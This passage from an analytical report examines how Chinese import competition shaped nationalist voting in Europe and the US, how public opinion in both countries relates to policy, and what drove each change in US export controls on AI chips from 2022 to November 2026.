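A region can also suffer for years without any national crisis. Between 1988 and 2007, China's share of manufactured imports into 15 Western European countries rose from about 1% to 7%. *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2017) tests whether the regions most exposed to these imports became more nationalistic. It uses 76 national elections, all held before the worst of the financial crisis, so the crash can't explain the results.

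They measured a region's exposure as

exposure = Σ (*L*ᵣⱼ / *L*ᵣ) × (Δ*M*ⱼ / *L*ⱼ),

where *L*ᵣⱼ / *L*ᵣ is the share of the region's workers in industry *j*, Δ*M*ⱼ is the rise in the country's imports from China in that industry over two years, and *L*ⱼ is the number of people the industry employs nationally. Suppose that textile imports rise by €500 per textile worker. A region with 20% of its workers in textiles then has an exposure of €100 per worker, while one with 5% has an exposure of €25.

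A simple comparison of regions could mislead because, for example, an economic boom draws in more imports and also makes voters happier with the government, which would hide any harm from trade. Colantone and Stanig therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to the United States to estimate how much of Europe's import growth came from changes inside China. This method works unless something else, such as consumer tastes, changed demand in Europe and America at the same time.

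Colantone and Stanig's main estimate is that an extra €50 of imports per worker, the gap between a lightly and a heavily exposed region, raised the radical-right vote by about 0.7 percentage points. Radical-right parties averaged 5% of the vote, so the effect is noticeable but modest. The estimate stays between 0.5 and 1 point when they allow regions with different industries, skills or immigrant populations to follow different trends. Without the adjustment based on American imports, it is 0.2 points.

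People who had not lost work to China also moved toward the radical right. In survey data covering about 60,000 voters, service workers and public employees in regions exposed to Chinese competition shifted about as much as others did. Colantone and Stanig think people vote on the condition of their community as well as their own income. A closed factory also means fewer customers for local shops.

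Colantone and Stanig argue that struggling workers no longer believe promises of compensation, because companies can move to avoid the taxes that would pay for it. Protection from imports then looks like the better offer, even from parties that often want a smaller welfare state. But trade policy is technical, and few voters understand anti-dumping rules, so politicians talk about the nation and "taking back control" instead. If this is right, the pressure comes from voters' hardship, but party leaders have a large part in deciding that it will take a nationalist form.

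The study's nationalism score also leaves out attitudes toward foreign rivals. A party scores higher for praising the national way of life, traditional morality, and law and order, or for criticising multiculturalism. A region could therefore become more nationalistic by this measure even if its voters had no opinion about China.

### The same imports in America

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and American factory towns lost many jobs. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) examines how this "China shock" affected American politics up to 2016, using a measure of local exposure similar to Colantone and Stanig's.

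Viewers in exposed areas switched toward Fox News, a conservative channel. Donors on the left and right gave more to campaigns, but moderates did not. Exposed districts became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress, usually a conservative one, and exposed counties shifted toward the Republican candidate for president. But the Republicans' overall share of the congressional vote barely changed. They gained seats because they won more votes in closely contested districts, while Democrats gained votes in districts that were not close.

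Exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those without one became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost in both. So job losses don't automatically lead to nationalism. Autor and colleagues cite economic models in which a shock makes people identify more strongly with a social group, such as the white working class, and others in which politicians inflame divisions to get their supporters to vote. They suspect that the two processes strengthen each other, but say they cannot separate these explanations from simple competition for public money. They call their evidence of an ideological shift "strong though not definitive".

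In a separate note on the 2016 election, the same economists estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Trump won those states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total. The estimate suggests that a modest local effect could have put a president with very different views on China into office. Many other things could also have changed such a close result, so the estimate doesn't make imports the main cause of Trump's victory.

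The timing weighs against any more direct link. The surge in Chinese exports had largely ended by 2010, but Washington did not impose broad tariffs until 2018 or its main chip controls until 2022. If lost factory jobs led to those policies, they did so slowly, by changing who held office.

The China shock also differs from a recession because it came from the rival itself, so its effects can't show what a purely domestic slump would do.

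Walter (2021) reviews the research in *The Backlash Against Globalization* and finds no large swing in public opinion, contrary to the popular view that voters turned against open trade. Instead, parties and politicians sceptical of globalisation gained influence and made it a political issue, and policies became more protectionist and nationalist as a result. This can be reconciled with the voting studies, since people may hold the same opinions for decades and start voting on them only when a politician raises the subject.

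### From factory towns to votes in Congress

Some of the best evidence that voters' hardship affects policy comes from Congress, because members vote on the same bill but represent different districts. Autor and colleagues cite a study by John Seungmin Kuk, Deborah Seligsohn and Jiakun Zhang, which found that members from districts harder hit by Chinese imports were more likely to support foreign-policy bills that rebuked China. Those bills went beyond trade, so economic damage seems to have made some legislators more hostile to China in general.

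James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, whose study Autor and colleagues also cite, found that import competition raised legislators' support for protectionist trade bills equally in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts, and by about twice as much in competitive ones. The larger effect suggests that members feared their voters. But members with safe seats also responded, perhaps because local companies lobbied them or because they sympathised with people they knew.

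These results don't transfer easily to technology. A legislator risks almost nothing by rebuking China, and a tariff protects local factories. A chip ban takes sales away from an American company and brings no jobs back to a town that lost them in furniture making. Congress has also become so united against China that differences between districts explain little. In December 2021 the House voted 428–1 to restrict imports from Xinjiang, the Chinese region where Beijing had detained huge numbers of Uyghurs, so representatives of hard-hit and prosperous districts must have voted the same way.

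The House split much more evenly over the CHIPS Act in 2022, passing it 243 to 187. Most Republicans voted against it after their leaders objected to an unrelated Democratic spending deal announced the day before. Party tactics therefore divided the House more than local exposure to China did, even though supporters presented the bill as a way to compete with Beijing.

### Whether Americans turned first

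Polls by the Pew Research Center suggest that American hostility toward China mostly rose after Washington's policy changed. If the public had pushed Washington into rivalry, hostility should have risen first. The share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of China was 47% in both 2017 and 2018, even though by 2018 the Trump administration had begun investigating China's technology practices and had named China as a strategic competitor. The share rose to 60% in 2019, during the tariff war, and reached 83% in 2023.

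The early part of this rise can't be due to the pandemic. Reports of mass detention in Xinjiang may have contributed, so politicians may not have been the only influence. The later figures are not perfectly comparable with the earlier ones, because Pew switched from telephone interviews to an online panel, and people tend to give harsher answers when no interviewer is listening.

Public opinion does not simply follow policy either. Trump raised tariffs on China twice in the weeks before Pew surveyed 3,605 adults in March 2025, yet the share with an unfavourable view of China had slipped to 77%. The share who called China an enemy, rather than a competitor or a partner, had fallen to 33% from 42% a year earlier. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey that July, 53% said the United States should pursue friendly cooperation with China rather than work to limit its power, up from 40% in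 2024. Policy had also softened by then, as Washington had agreed a trade truce and said it would let Nvidia resume some chip sales to China.

The video app TikTok is a better test of opinion about technology, because its Chinese ownership became a national issue and most Americans had heard of it. Pew found that support for a government ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 38% that autumn. In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's owner to sell it or face a ban. By early 2025, support had fallen to 34%, with about a third of Americans opposed and another third unsure. Congress acted while public support was falling, so voters can hardly have forced it to act, though with so many undecided, they didn't prevent it from acting either.

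Survey answers about a popular app may not predict opinion about chips, which few voters see. People are more likely to notice a data centre they blame for higher electricity bills. Experiments on trade and foreign investment more closely resemble the choice governments face over technology, because researchers can vary who gains from a deal.

In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim (2017) presented Americans with trade policies that differed in how they affected the United States and its trading partner. Americans preferred policies that helped other Americans, but those who saw trade as a contest between countries preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt the partner over one that helped both. In Grieco's formula, they had a high *k*, meaning they were sensitive to relative gains. A politician who describes AI as a race encourages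 people to think this way, and could create support for export controls as well as respond to it.

Retaliation can also win public support. For *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment*, Adam Chilton, Helen Milner and Dustin Tingley ran experiments in the United States and China on attitudes to foreign takeovers of domestic companies. People in both countries were more opposed when the buyer's government did not allow similar takeovers at home. Each new restriction may therefore make the other country's public more willing to accept one in return, even if people there have not become more nationalistic.

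### Whether Chinese nationalism has risen

Many Western analysts have attributed China's more assertive policy since about 2009 to rising popular nationalism. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, tested this claim in *Is Chinese Nationalism Rising?* (2017), using surveys of Beijing residents from 1998 to 2015. The surveys asked, for example, whether people would rather be citizens of China than of any other country. Johnston found no steady rise in nationalism. Most measures had fallen since around 2009, and younger people were less nationalistic than their elders.

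If Johnston is right, the government became more combative while the public in its capital became less nationalistic by these measures. This is evidence against the idea that the public was pushing the government. But the surveys covered only one unusually prosperous city, and they ended before the tariffs and chip controls, which may well have increased resentment of the United States.

Pride in one's country is also different from wanting a tough foreign policy. In *How Hawkish Is the Chinese Public?* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss, who studies Chinese politics at Johns Hopkins University, examined five surveys that asked directly about policy. Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish on questions such as military spending and disputed islands. Younger people may have been more hawkish than older ones, even if they felt no stronger attachment to the nation. The two studies are therefore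 compatible, and the policy questions Weiss examined are more useful for predicting what the public would accept in a dispute.

People may not answer such surveys sincerely. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) asked some Chinese respondents directly whether they supported the government, and asked others only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that they didn't have to reveal their view on any one statement. Support was about 25 percentage points lower with the second method. People may also exaggerate their agreement with official positions on the United States, but those who think Beijing is too soft might hide that opinion too.

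Chinese views of the United States can also change quickly. Surveys by Tsinghua University indicated somewhat warmer feelings in 2025, though from a very low level. This warming is hard to explain if deep and steadily growing nationalism determines how people see the rivalry.

### Protests that Beijing allows or stops

The Chinese government can influence how much public anger other countries see. In her 2014 book *Powerful Patriots*, Weiss argues that it uses nationalist protests in diplomacy. A protest against foreigners is dangerous for an authoritarian government, because the crowd may turn on its rulers, who can't easily disperse it without looking unpatriotic. Allowing one anyway can convince a foreign government that Beijing has little room to compromise, while stopping one early suggests that it has more.

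China's handling of two disputes with the United States helps distinguish public pressure on leaders from leaders' use of nationalism. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The American government called it an accident. The Chinese authorities let crowds throw stones at the American embassy and even provided buses for students. In April 2001, an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died. The public was angry again, but the authorities prevented protests and released the American crew after 11 days. If public anger had dictated policy, the authorities would probably have responded more similarly in the two cases.

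In Weiss's argument, protests work as a signal only because the protesters are sincerely angry and might get out of control. Foreign officials have to guess whether Beijing is struggling to contain a crowd or has chosen to encourage one, and they may stop believing a government that uses this tactic often.

A government that encourages nationalism can also become its target. Solingen describes how the German state, industrial cartels and the military funded nationalist groups before 1914, including a navy league that campaigned for more battleships. She warns of "competitive outbidding", in which factions compete to appear the most patriotic and pull moderates into doing the same. By 1911 German nationalists were attacking the Kaiser's government for conceding too much in a dispute over Morocco. Chinese leaders have more control over the press and public organisations than the Kaiser did,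 which lowers this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Whether leaders can back down

Experiments can help estimate how much public support Chinese leaders would lose by backing down. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) asked Chinese respondents to imagine a military crisis with Japan over disputed islands. The government in the story backed down, but its justification varied between respondents. Disapproval fell when it appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country, mentioned the economic cost of fighting, or accepted mediation by the United Nations. Leaders who control the news can choose whichever explanation reduces disapproval most.

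Weiss and Allan Dafoe reached a partly similar conclusion in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). Chinese respondents disapproved when their government explicitly threatened force and then did nothing, so even a government that faces no elections loses public approval when it fails to carry out a threat. But respondents approved of vague tough talk that led to no action. They were also more willing to accept restraint if the government promised success later.

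All these experiments concerned islands, about which many Chinese people have strong feelings. Retreating over technology should usually be easier, because an official can quietly approve an export licence. The promise of later success also suits the chip contest, since Beijing can tell its citizens that it is buying American chips only until Chinese ones are good enough. A leader who had publicly promised to stop buying American chips would have less freedom. Officials can also take offence without public pressure, as some reportedly did in 2025 when an American minister spoke of selling China inferior chips.

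### Permission more than pressure

The evidence that hardship produces nationalist voting is much stronger than the evidence that nationalist voting produces technology controls. Studies of banking crises and of Chinese imports use different countries, periods and methods, and both find gains for the nationalist right. The evidence that voters influence policy comes mostly from congressional votes on trade and from rebukes of China. For chip controls, the order of events suggests that policy influenced voters instead, since American opinion hardened after the government had begun to treat China as a rival.

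Public opinion in the United States and China seems mainly to allow policies rather than force them. Hostility toward China made it safe for American politicians to support export controls but did not oblige them to. Trump loosened the controls on Nvidia's chips in 2025 even though about three-quarters of Americans still viewed China unfavourably. The Chinese government has even more freedom because it can decide which grievances the public hears about and which protests go ahead.

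Public opinion probably constrains leaders most when they make a visible concession, such as signing an agreement to lift controls. Opponents can then accuse them of weakness, and members of Congress from competitive districts have the most reason to worry about that accusation. Leaders can often avoid this by changing policy through licences that few voters hear about.

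## What drove each change in US controls on AI chips

Between October 2022 and November 2026, Washington made eleven major changes to its controls on AI chips and the companies that buy them. Seven tightened the controls and four loosened them. The United States had no recession in those years, so an economic crisis at home can't explain any of the changes.

| Change | Official reason | US economy | Pressure at home | View it fits best |
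|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022, tighter: first broad controls | Chinese weapons and surveillance | High inflation, low unemployment | Both parties wary of China; chip makers opposed | Power and technology |
| Oct 2023, tighter: redesigned chips covered | Gaps in the first rule | Fast growth | As in 2022 | Power and technology |
| Dec 2024, tighter: memory chips, 140 new names on the blacklist | Chinese chipmaking | Steady growth | President leaving office | Power and technology |
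| Jan 2025, tighter: AI Diffusion Rule | Hostile users of AI | Steady growth | President leaving office; industry opposed | Power and technology |
| Apr 2025, tighter: H20 ban | Chinese supercomputers | Tariff shock | Alarm at the Chinese developer DeepSeek | Mixed: power and nationalism |
| May 2025, looser: Diffusion Rule dropped | Burden on firms and allies | Tariff shock | Chip makers | Restraint by trading interests |
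| Jul–Aug 2025, looser: H20 allowed | Keeping China on American chips | Growth, but magnet shortages | Nvidia and manufacturers | Restraint by fear of retaliation |
| Sep 2025, tighter: affiliates rule | Evasion through subsidiaries | Growth | Officials who wanted stricter enforcement | Power and technology |
| Nov 2025, looser: affiliates rule suspended | Trade truce | Growth | Farmers and manufacturers | Restraint by fear of retaliation |
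| Dec 2025–Jan 2026, looser: H200 allowed | Keeping China on American chips | Growth | Nvidia in favour, much of Congress against | Restraint by trading interests |
| Nov 2026, tighter: remote access | Evasion through foreign data centres | No recession | Scandal and Congress | Power for the aim, domestic politics for the timing |

### Biden's four rules

The controls of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100, which scored 4,992, to 400 gigabytes a second, renamed the chip the A800 and continued to sell it to China legally.

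Three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". In Grieco's terms, he was announcing a higher *k*, the weight a government gives to its rival gaining more than it does.

Americans were worried about the economy in autumn 2022. Consumer prices had risen 8.2% in a year, early estimates showed output shrinking in the first half of the year, and a congressional election was a month away. But unemployment was only 3.5%, and Democrats hardly campaigned on the rule on chip link speeds. The chip industry was doing worse than the wider economy. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October was 17% lower than a year earlier. A slump had helped the industry win protection from Japan in 1985, but the 2022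 controls took sales away from the industry while it was in a slump.

The Commerce Department closed the gap that had allowed A800 sales to China on 17 October 2023, four weeks before Biden met Xi near San Francisco. It dropped the test of link speed and added limits on a chip's computing power relative to its size. The US economy was then growing at an annual rate of almost 5%, yet the controls tightened much as they had when there was anxiety about the economy.

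Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,370, just below one of the new limits, 2,400. The H20 calculates slowly but reads its memory quickly, which makes it better for running a finished model than for training one. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get under her limits, she would restrict it the next day. She never restricted the H20, but the pattern of redesign and revision explains part of the later tightening. Once a government sets a technical limit, it has to keep revising it to get the same effect, whatever is happening in its economy.

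Biden's last two rules came after his party lost the 2024 election. On 2 December, his administration added 140 names to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, and tightened controls on chipmaking. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), the aim was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI. On 3 December, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

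The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a global licensing requirement for advanced chips and controlled the weights of closed AI models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely. Most other countries were limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each by the end of 2027, unless the buyers met security conditions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying those who accept such conditions.

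Diversionary theory doesn't fit either rule, because an outgoing president has no election to win. Biden's officials more likely wanted to finish their work before Trump took office, and perhaps to limit what he could undo.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from American allies. Nvidia had attacked the rule on the day it appeared. Trump was also visiting the Gulf that week, and governments there wanted to build large data centres. The change of president, and of the companies and governments the president listened to, explains the reversal better than the balance of power with China, which had barely moved in four months.

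### The H20 and the magnets

A month earlier, in April 2025, Trump's administration had itself tightened controls. It told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the H20 to China because buyers might use the chip in a supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use.

The timing partly supports the view that nationalist politics intensifies rivalry. Trump, who had campaigned on hostility to Chinese trade, restricted the H20 in the same month that he raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. But officials had discussed restricting the chip before the tariffs, and many had become more worried in January, when DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones despite the controls. They could have made the same decision for security reasons without a trade war.

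China's response to the tariffs did more to change US chip controls than the state of the American economy did. On 4 April China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Car makers use these magnets in motors, brakes and steering, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. In May Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets.

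In July the US government agreed to let H20 sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal over magnets. Other officials argued that Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's chips also depend on its software, and would switch to Huawei if they couldn't buy them. The next month Nvidia and another chip designer, AMD, agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. That condition is hard to defend on security grounds, because the payment doesn't make the chips any less dangerous in Chinese hands. Lawyers also doubted that it was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

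Output fell slightly in the first quarter of 2025, when companies rushed to import goods before the tariffs, but grew at an annual rate of almost 4% in the second. The administration therefore gave way during a recovery. Davis and Pelc would expect a government to hesitate when the other side can retaliate, though in their data this restraint appeared mainly in countries with serious crises. In the H20 case, a shortage of one component was enough to make the administration give way.

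### From the affiliates rule to Busan

The same sequence followed on a larger scale in the autumn. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. It wanted to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, but the change affected thousands of Chinese companies at once.

On 9 October Beijing announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. The requirement would have applied even to sales between two other countries, much as the American foreign direct product rule does. China would also have reviewed each sale of rare earths for making the most advanced chips. Nvidia's suppliers could then have faced a shortage. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff the next day, and US share prices had their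 sharpest fall since April.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). Washington also cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20% to 10%. China promised to buy American soybeans, after buying almost none since the spring. Like the grain farmers Reagan spared in 1981, soybean growers were an important constituency for a Republican president.

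Copeland's theory explains the start of this exchange. Chinese officials had reason to take the affiliates rule as a sign that more restrictions would follow, and they prepared to cut off the United States in turn. The theory explains the end less well, because both governments suspended their restrictions once each had seen what the other could do. The suspensions lasted only a year, so each side could still threaten to reimpose its restrictions.

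### The H200 licences

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. An H200 has nearly seven times the computing power of an H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formalised the change in January by introducing case-by-case review of licence applications.

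The rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test samples before the chips go to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, no company based in China may control the laboratory, and buyers must have procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The testing requirement also makes the payment easier to collect, because chips made in Taiwan must first enter the United States, where the US government can charge a 25% import tariff instead of taxing an export.

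Few H200s seem to have reached Chinese customers. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China. In November, Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* described Nvidia as having lost access to China's domestic market. Chinese officials had discouraged purchases, so low sales are poor evidence of how many chips Washington was willing to let Nvidia export.

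Nvidia's lobbying explains the H200 concession better than China's leverage does. China's leverage is a weaker explanation here than it was for the H20 decision, because the truce was already in force and the terms the White House published did not mention the H200.

### Lobbyists and legislators

Nvidia's revenue in China grew from $7 billion in the year to January 2022 to $17 billion in the year to January 2025. Its sales elsewhere grew faster, so China's share of its revenue fell from 26% to 13%. Nvidia still had more money at risk in China than before, which may have given it more reason to fight the controls.

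Other American companies wanted tighter controls. In 2025 senators proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. Microsoft supported it publicly, and Amazon reportedly did so privately. Both companies buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have had priority over Chinese competitors. Nvidia opposed the bill, and Congress left it out of the annual defence act as Trump was announcing the H200 decision.

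Congress kept pressing for tighter controls. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass Michael Lawler's bill extending export controls to remote access. The Korea Times reported that senators were considering bills that would let Congress review licences for sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and compel allies to match American restrictions on Chinese chip makers. In June a House member proposed an amendment that called chip controls "a bipartisan priority across multiple administrations" (House Rules Committee, 2026).

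That agreement makes it harder for either party to win votes by appearing tougher on chips. It also makes the president politically vulnerable if he appears softer than both parties. He can change most controls without Congress, so legislators have influenced him mainly by holding hearings, threatening laws and embarrassing him. The Senate had still not passed Lawler's bill when the administration issued a regulation in November 2026 that achieved much of the bill's purpose.

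### What the November rule requires

The rule of 16 November 2026 took effect three days later. Its main provision requires suppliers to get a licence for chips going to an overseas data centre that will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to certain customers. These customers are companies headquartered in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, and the foreign subsidiaries of those companies.

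The limit equals about 758 H100s or H200s, which score 15,832 TPP each. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so the limit is about 333 of those chips, which would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's Blackwell racks.

A company could still do useful work below the limit. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training of V3, its December 2024 model. That would take about five months on 750 H100s. The best models of 2026 need far more computing power, so training one within the limit would be impractical.

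A data centre's owner can't avoid the limit just by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. Ten unconnected data centres with 700 H100s each would apparently stay below the limit. They would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but each could run its own copy of a finished model for a different group of users. The rule is therefore probably a greater obstacle to training AI than to running it.

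Exporters have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information, the rule presumes that the exporter knew it needed a licence, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Exporters therefore have a strong reason to refuse data centres that withhold such information.

A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Washington considers these countries unusually likely routes for diverting chips. About 40 countries already faced such a requirement. The Korea Times reported that Singapore and Malaysia were investigating whether chips or servers had gone on to other countries.

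The exemptions are fairly generous:

- American-headquartered companies don't need the new licence to bring chips into the five countries, but their suppliers must report the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. This exemption does not extend to the rule on data centres with Chinese customers.
- A data centre can exceed the limit if it provides the computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows people, and if the government receives specified information. The same chips could train a language model, so much depends on how officials check this.
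- Chips for the United Arab Emirates still benefit from the favourable treatment that Washington introduced in July 2026. Most need a licence, but officials presume that they will approve it.

Data centres that already provided more than the permitted amount have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". Washington can't easily remove chips from a data centre in Malaysia, but it can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips. The Legal 500 notes that the rule leaves unclear what happens to a data centre that has applied for a licence but not received one when the 90 days end. According to Morrison Foerster, some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are open to dispute.

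The rule also tightens checks on the factories that make and package advanced chips, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials will consider licences for data centres case by case.

### Why the rule came in November

The official reason for the remote access rule was to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on physical exports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Singh cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Chinese AI had also improved. In July the developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which many people saw as a large step toward the leading American systems.

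Rented chips had therefore become more important to the balance of power, which is why officials wanted such a rule. But Chinese companies had been renting chips in Southeast Asia since the first controls, and the House had voted to close the gap ten months earlier, so something else must explain why the rule was delayed and then came suddenly.

A scandal that weakened the department in charge best explains the change. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting some of the chips to China, which the company denies. From late October, press reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence reportedly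 suspects of spying for China. China denies the allegation, and Huang has denied giving her secrets. Huang resigned on 12 November, though Nvidia later reinstated him.

The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised the Commerce Department on television. He said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US trade representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export-control list (Associated Press, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). "Commerce has the pen," he said. Three days later, the Commerce Department issued a rule that it described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

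In Clary's terms, the Commerce Department had been a veto player. The veto players he studied usually blocked moves toward peace, but existing policy here was relatively permissive, so the department's veto blocked a move toward confrontation. The scandal made the veto too politically damaging to keep using. A domestic shock can therefore make policy more confrontational by changing which officials decide, without making anyone more nationalistic.

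The Commerce and Justice departments defended their record in a joint statement, saying that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company the following month. If so, the rule was not needed to stop new sales to Megaspeed. It was meant to address the wider practice of renting chips and to answer the accusation that officials had tolerated it.

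Republicans' losses in the congressional election on 3 November probably mattered less, because a 132-page regulation is difficult to write in 13 days. The administration did hurry, using a procedure that lets a rule take effect before the public can comment, which agencies often keep for emergencies (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The defeat may have made the president's advisers more anxious about investigations by the next Congress, but Republicans were already demanding answers. By mid-November the Republican chairmen of House committees had asked Huang and a senior Commerce official to appear, and two leading Democrats had told Lutnick to preserve his records (Financial Express, *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*).

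The dates of the seven tightenings give little sign that elections drive the controls. Only the October 2022 rule came in the three months before a congressional election. Such periods make up an eighth of the time, so chance alone would put about one of seven rules in them. Counting a smaller September 2024 rule on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment would make it two of eight, which is too few to reveal a pattern.

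Trump also did not act that week like a leader seeking a foreign quarrel. He described relations with China as very good, said he understood both sides of the dispute within his Cabinet, and left to meet Xi for the third time that year. Some officials may have wanted the rule as something to bargain with at the meeting. This is only an inference from the rule's design, since the 90-day period and the discretion over licences would make concessions easy.

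### Leverage without a recession

In 2025 the US administration allowed H20 sales to China and suspended the affiliates rule after shortages caused or threatened by Chinese retaliation had alarmed American manufacturers. If economic pain made governments more hostile, we would expect it to have tightened controls instead. But these shortages were a narrower problem than a recession, and China could end them by issuing export licences, whereas it would have nothing as valuable to offer in an ordinary recession.

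Washington's decision to tighten its controls again in 2026 is harder to explain, because China still dominated the supply of rare earths. Washington may have been willing to act partly because the new rule was less provocative than the affiliates rule. It did not add thousands of Chinese companies to a blacklist or cancel the H200 policy, and it put most of the immediate burden on data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department threatened to punish countries that tolerated evasion, but those countries have much less power to retaliate than China. Fear of China's response may therefore have influenced the rule's form, even though it no longer stopped Washington from tightening controls.

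The Tech Portal reported that Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. By early November, it apparently expected policy to move toward such limits. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were hurrying to reserve computing power abroad before a rule arrived. An announced or expected control can thus temporarily increase purchases, which weakens its effect.

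### Pressure after the rule

The rule did not satisfy Congress. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, learned that Lutnick no longer planned to testify about Nvidia and said on 1 December that he would vote to compel him to, according to Bloomberg's *Senator says US Commerce Secretary Lutnick will not testify on Nvidia*. Senators from both parties wanted to know why the Commerce Department had taken so long to close the gap. The White House said the same day that Lutnick would attend a rescheduled hearing. Reuters' *White House says Lutnick to testify about Nvidia exports before Senate committee* reports that a growing number of lawmakers objected to the administration's refusal to blacklist dozens of other Chinese companies. That refusal suggests that the truce still restrained the White House in decisions that would directly hurt Chinese firms.

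The rule did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting as planned at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could still endanger the truce. The two leaders could have another chance to negotiate in mid-December, when the United States is due to host the G20 group of large economies in Florida. Comments on the rule close on 19 January 2027, a month before existing data centres need their licences. If the administration approves most of the applications, the rule will have helped it answer its critics in Congress more than it reduced China's access to chips.

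## China's slowdown and its drive for self-reliance

The United States changed its chip controls eleven times without a recession, so it is a poor case for studying the effects of economic trouble. China is a better one because its official growth rate fell from about 10% a year in the 2000s to 6% by 2019. Slower growth may have made Beijing more eager to replace foreign chips. But China already wanted to replace them before the slowdown, and it made its fastest progress after Washington began restricting sales.

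### Ambitions from the boom years

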